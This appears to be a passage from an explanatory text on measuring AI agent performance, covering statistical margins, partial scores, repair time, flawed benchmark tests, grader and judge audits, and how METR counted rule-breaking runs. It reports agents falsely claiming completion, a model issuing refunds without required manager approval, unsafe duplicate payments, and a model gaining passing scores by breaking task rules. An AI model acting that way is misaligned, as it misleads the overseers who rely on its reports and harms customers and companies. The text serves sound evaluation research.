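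The study's "meltdown" detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks, although the model's mean partial score on those tasks was 0.87. A mean that high can include some runs that go badly wrong. But in the full study, the detector required only that the agent's tool use be varied and becoming more varied, which could also be true of an agent doing legitimate, complicated work.

### How uncertain is a score?

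Khanal and colleagues report a success rate of 79.8% for DeepSeek V3 on the longest tasks, with a 95% margin of error of 7.6 percentage points. The usual formula for the margin on a pass rate p from n independent results is

1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n]

The published margin fits a sample size of 99, the number of tasks, which gives 7.9 points. Counting all three runs of each task separately (n = 297) would give only 4.6 points. Counting tasks is safer, because three runs of one task provide less information about other tasks than single runs of three different tasks.

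More generally, suppose there are T tasks with r runs each. Let B be the variance between the tasks' true average scores, and W the average variance between runs of the same task. The variance of the overall mean is

B/T + W/(Tr)

For the steady agent, B is 0.25 and W is 0. With 99 tasks its margin is 9.8 points, and extra runs can't reduce it. For the erratic agent, B is 0 and W is 0.25. Its margin is 5.7 points with three runs per task and 1.8 points with thirty. Someone can leave out B/T only if they care about just these 99 tasks and don't want to generalise to similar ones.

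The same approach works for partial scores. The researcher averages the runs of each task, calculates the standard deviation of those task averages and divides it by √T. If the task averages have a standard deviation of 0.30 across 99 tasks, the standard error is 0.03 and the 95% margin is about 0.06. The individual checks don't count as separate tests because they can fail together. In the invoice job, one mistyped amount caused three of the 36 checks to fail.

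Two agents' average scores may differ reliably even if their margins of error overlap, provided the agents attempted the same tasks. Suppose the averages are 0.66 and 0.63, each with a margin of 0.06. The average difference is 0.03, and if the per-task differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, its margin is only 0.02. This margin is smaller because hard tasks lower both agents' scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation.

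The simple formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on the 30–120 minute tasks was 2.0%, with a published margin of 2.5 points, so the range extends below zero. A Wilson interval, a standard method that avoids this problem, runs from 0.6% to 7.1% for two successes in 99 tasks. Even with no successes in 99 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. These margins cover only chance in the sampling of tasks and runs, not mistakes by the grader.

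### Averages of grades

Some partial scores start as grades with a clear order but no clear spacing between them. Averaging EverydayBench's five-point grades, for example, assumes that going from 1 to 3 is as large an improvement as going from 3 to 5. Goal attainment scaling makes a similar assumption when it adds up levels from −2 to +2.

Suppose one agent partly completes all ten of its jobs, and another fully completes four and fails six. If a partly completed job is worth 0.5, the first agent is ahead, with an average of 0.50 to the second's 0.40. If it is worth 0.3, the first agent's average drops to 0.30 and the second is ahead. Both values place partial completion between failure and full completion, so we can't tell from the grades alone which agent did better.

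If one agent has at least as many jobs as another at or above every grade, its average can't be lower under any values that keep the grades in order. Neither agent in the example meets this condition, since one has more jobs that are at least partly complete and the other has more that are fully complete. Publishing the number of jobs at each grade lets readers check the condition and apply their own values when neither agent meets it.

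## Does a higher partial score mean a more useful result?

Results that all score 0.8 can differ in how useful they are. Eight correct invoices out of ten may be worth about 80% of the full job, because each correct invoice is useful by itself. Four fifths of a bridge is worth nothing to drivers. It could still be worth a lot to a builder who can add the last fifth, unless the foundations are in the wrong place and someone has to pay for demolition first.

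The value of unfinished work depends on what the next person has to do with it. If that person would need H minutes to do the whole job alone, then

Time saved = H − (C + F + L)

Here C is the time it takes to check the agent's work, F is the time it takes to repair and finish it, and L is any harm the agent did, converted into minutes. Effort-to-Satisfaction, the measure of remaining effort described earlier, corresponds to F alone.

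Suppose a bookkeeper needs six minutes for each of the ten invoices and 20 minutes for the report, so the whole job takes 80 minutes. The agent in the running example passed 29 of the 36 checks (0.81). Correcting the mistyped amount takes one minute, entering the tenth invoice takes six, and fixing the report's figures takes three, so F is 10 minutes. But the agent reported that everything was done, so the bookkeeper has to compare all ten invoices with the accounts to find these problems. At two minutes per invoice, C is 20 minutes, and the agent saves 80 − 10 − 20 = 50 minutes.

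A second agent enters seven invoices correctly and lists the three it did not enter. Its report has the right period, recipient and layout but incomplete figures, so it passes 24 of the 36 checks (0.67). The bookkeeper needs 21 minutes to finish the job. If the bookkeeper can rely on the agent's list and skip checking the entries, this agent saves 59 minutes, more than the first agent, which scored higher. If the bookkeeper has to check the seven entries anyway, it saves 45 minutes, less than the first agent.

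Skipping the check on the first agent's work saves money only until the mistakes take effect. The company then pays one supplier 1,540 instead of 1,450 and doesn't pay another at all.

### Code that passes its tests

Some of the few measurements of repair time come from programming. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects. The people who maintain the projects had taken 1.3 hours per job on average. The agent's code passed all the original developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found that none was ready to use. Every one had at least three of five kinds of problem, such as missing documentation or badly formatted code.

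METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission usable, and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. This implies that the eleven that had failed averaged about 48 minutes. The submissions that passed therefore needed roughly half as much repair time, but they still needed work equal to about a third of the original job. The estimates are very rough, and they don't come from the developers who wrote the original code.

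In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes. Five models had written the changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how far it had come toward being acceptable.

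Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also asked the maintainers to review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which gives a model with a 34% acceptance rate an adjusted score of 50%.

Across the five models, about 56% of attempts passed the tests, and about 21% both passed and satisfied a maintainer. METR reports this gap as 34.9 percentage points, or 24.2 after the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

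The gap might exist because maintainers rejected nearly finished work over small details. METR checked this by counting a change as successful if a maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to acceptance, a standard that about 85% of the human-written changes met. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores. Before the adjustment, the looser standard reduced the gap from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of the rejected changes were nearly acceptable.

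The reasons for rejection also affect the repair time. Some changes only broke the project's style rules, while others damaged unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was hardly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its rejected changes passed the tests and had only poor code quality. Those changes probably take less time to repair, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

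METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because a human developer normally gets comments and revises the change, whereas the models had one attempt each. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The study covers a single benchmark and harness, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that evidence is weak because the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that led the field at release.

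### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail work that deserves to pass. METR's maintainers reviewed the 31 changes, across 27 problems, that had failed the tests, and found a valid change for only one problem. But a much larger audit by OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

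- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular details of the code that the instructions didn't mention. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for. In one case, the instructions described one fault and the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

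The two results are compatible because a test strict enough to reject some correct solutions can also reject a change that is wrong. OpenAI also chose problems that a strong model found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500.

If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. But models did solve some of them, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or details of the instructions for some problems, because it had been trained on them. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had been trained on more of the answers. For these two reasons, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended a newer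 benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. In 9.4% of the tasks, the problem human reviewers identified most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

### A second look at failed runs

Automatic graders make similar mistakes outside programming. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues checked a grader's verdicts on 165 tasks on shopping, forum, map and software websites. GPT-5.5 attempted every task in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without a written guide to useful steps. Reviewers then checked every run the grader had failed against screenshots and the state of the website. They did not accept the agent's own notes as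 proof.

| Setting | Successes according to the grader | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guide | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| 15 actions, with guide | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| 25 actions, no guide | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| 25 actions, with guide | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The review found 47 successes that the grader had missed, including correct answers in an unexpected format and real changes to the websites. The corrections also affected comparisons between settings. Without a guide, raising the action limit by ten appeared to reduce the number of successes by six, but after the review the difference was one task. Gan and colleagues caution against comparing the two action limits directly, and they ran each task only once per setting.

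The reviewers looked only at failed runs, so their corrections could only raise the scores. Any run the grader wrongly passed still counts as a pass. METR's study examined mainly changes that had passed and found that some should have failed, so a complete audit needs to sample both passed and failed runs.

The audit also compared the progress agents claimed with the progress reviewers could verify. In the setting with 25 actions and a guide, 102 runs still failed after the corrections. In 18 of them the agent claimed to be at least 80% finished, and in seven it claimed 100%. Reviewers could assess 40 failed runs in which the agent had used all its actions. The highest verified progress in these runs averaged 56%. Eight reached at least 80%, and none reached 100%.

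Reported progress came mostly at the start. The first action added an average of 23.6 percentage points, the second 19.0, and the sixth only 4.2. The later steps may be harder, as in the hacking exercises, so an agent that reports 70% progress after six actions may have far more than 30% of the effort left.

In one task, an agent had to produce a February sales report for a manager. It opened the right page and entered the dates, but stopped before running the report. The result is worthless for now because the manager has no sales figures, but someone who knows what is missing can finish the task in moments.

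### Claims and records

An agent that falsely reports success makes the missing work harder to find. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured this with ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system for testing agents on simulated business tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records such as bookings and insurance claims. Ordinary code then compares the final database with the correct one. An attempt passes only if the agent has made every required change and no others.

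Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent replies that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, which the traveller would discover on arrival.

Li, Ko and colleagues measured how often such failures could pass for successes. Twelve models made 121,680 attempts in total, of which 79,853 failed. In 67.2% of the failures, the agent changed at least one record, got no error from its last tool call, and ended with a message that signalled completion. Someone reading the conversation and the list of tool calls could easily have accepted these runs as successes.

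The counts also limit how far those signs can be trusted. There were 53,697 failures that looked complete and 41,827 successes. Even if every success looked complete, only 44% of the runs that looked complete would be correct. The figure would be higher for a strong model alone, because the twelve models together passed only 34% of their attempts, while Claude Opus 5, the best model in the paper, passed 66.5%.

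The failures also differed in how much damage they did. In 25.4% of them, the agent left out a required change, and in 43.3% it made a change it shouldn't have (some runs had both problems). Making a missing change only takes time, but an unwanted change has to be undone, which may no longer be possible.

In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a traveller wants to exchange a suite in a $1,450 booking for a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's prior approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and marked the request as solved. After further training, the model left the booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts, but one attempt failed because a label was missing from a record. The missing label and an unauthorised refund both receive a zero from the grader. They might also receive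 almost the same partial score if it were based only on the number of correct records.

### Paying for work that nobody checks

If an agent almost always gets a task right, the company can stop checking that task, and the cost of checking, C, falls to zero. Microsoft therefore calculated two prices from the total cost of running every task 20 times. One divides that cost by the number of successful attempts, and the other divides it by the number of tasks that the model passed all 20 times.

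| Model | Success on one attempt | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Cost per success | Cost per task always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.2% | 241 of 507 | $0.28 | $7.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 of 507 | $0.13 | $6.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 of 507 | $0.13 | $9.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 of 507 | $0.29 | $7.45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 of 507 | $0.18 | $24.36 |

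GPT-6 Astra has a lower success rate than GPT-5.4, but there are 103 more tasks that it passes every time. GPT-5.4 is the better choice if a person reviews every result, because it succeeds more often and each success costs less than half as much. GPT-6 Astra can safely do more of the work without review. Qwen3.8-27B's successes are cheap, but the company would rarely know in advance which attempts would succeed.

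The costs are estimates from list prices and leave out the time people spend checking and the damage from failures. Twenty successes also don't guarantee future success, since an agent with a true success rate of 86% would pass all 20 attempts about 5% of the time.

### How far do model judges agree with people?

Comparing records works only if the records show whether a requirement was met. For the few requirements they don't cover, such as telling the traveller that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room, ThinkingBox uses a model judge. The judge answers a narrow yes-or-no question, and only 30 of the 507 tasks need a judge. Judges that answer broader questions have more room for error. Gan and colleagues cite earlier findings that model judges can favour an answer because of its position or because they generated it themselves.

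The overall rate of agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Li, Ko and colleagues had two model judges look for invented facts in 19,390 messages from ThinkingBox's simulated customers. The judges agreed on 97.4% of the messages before discussing the rest. But about 93% of the messages contained nothing invented, so two judges who flagged messages at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

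κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If each judge flagged about 7% of the messages, they would agree by chance on 0.07² + 0.93², or 87%, of them. Kappa is then (0.974 − 0.870)/(1 − 0.870) = 0.80. This is still good agreement, though less impressive than the raw agreement rate of 97.4%.

Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. Two people reviewed a sample of 120 messages and confirmed most of the judges' verdicts that a message contained nothing invented, but far fewer of the verdicts that a message contained something invented. The judges were therefore less reliable on the rare verdict that the researchers were looking for.

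OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro compared models with people on a harder question, whether a task was broken and why. On the tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, software engineers' judgements overlapped with those of the investigating agents in 74% of the categories the agents had chosen. The agents' review was more lenient, finding 200 broken tasks compared with 249 in the engineers' review. A researcher made the final decision on each task in the agents' review.

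A judge's mistakes change some scores more than others. Let p be the true success rate, a the share of good work that the judge passes and b the share of bad work that it passes. The reported success rate is

ap + b(1 − p)

Suppose a judge passes 95% of good work and 10% of bad work. An agent with a true success rate of 60% gets a reported rate of 61%, which is almost exactly right. An agent with a true rate of 10% gets 18.5%, nearly double. Evaluators can correct for this by calculating

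p = (reported rate − b) / (a − b)

To estimate a and b, people have to grade a sample of the same work. The estimates may not apply to another agent, particularly one whose mistakes are harder to see.

### Completed but unsafe

Even a perfect grader of completed work can miss harm done along the way. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) therefore grades agents on both correctness and safety. It has 100 everyday tasks in workspaces with messy files and conflicting information. Twelve models attempted them in five harnesses, for a total of 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 62.5%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 61.4% at about a sixth of the estimated cost.

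Of the 53,100 runs, 26,151 met the correctness requirements, but 2,589 of those failed on safety, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026). Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) puts safety failures at 15.7% of all runs. Together, these figures give four groups:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.4% | 4.9% |
| Not correct | 39.9% | 10.8% |

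Correct runs were unsafe less often than the others (about 10% compared with about 21%), but someone who saw only the correctness score would still accept those unsafe runs. Adding correctness and safety into one score would also hide the problem, and an idle agent could again get unearned credit, this time for being safe.

The unsafe runs included mistakes relevant to the invoice example. *日常生活成AI最大考驗？* (張, 2026) reports that in one group of tasks, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect invoice payments in 40.3% of runs. An agent could process nine invoices perfectly and pay the tenth twice. If the duplicate payment is large, L can exceed everything the agent saved on the other nine.

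### Three time horizons for one model

Evaluators also have to decide how to count a run in which the agent got a passing score by breaking the rules of the task. This decision made an enormous difference in June 2026, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected rule-breaking more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, measured in human working time, in three ways:

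| Runs that broke the rules | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates differ because evaluators treat rule-breaking runs differently. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It completes four within the rules, gets a passing score on another four by breaking them, and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if the rule-breaking runs count as failures, 67% (four out of six) if the evaluator leaves them out, and 80% if they count as successes. Time horizons exaggerate these differences, because a modest change in the success rate on long tasks can greatly change the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

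METR's standard method counts these runs as failures. That suits someone who wants to know how much usable work the model will do, since a result that breaks the rules isn't what they asked for. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks properly. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for abilities it didn't demonstrate. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

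METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.
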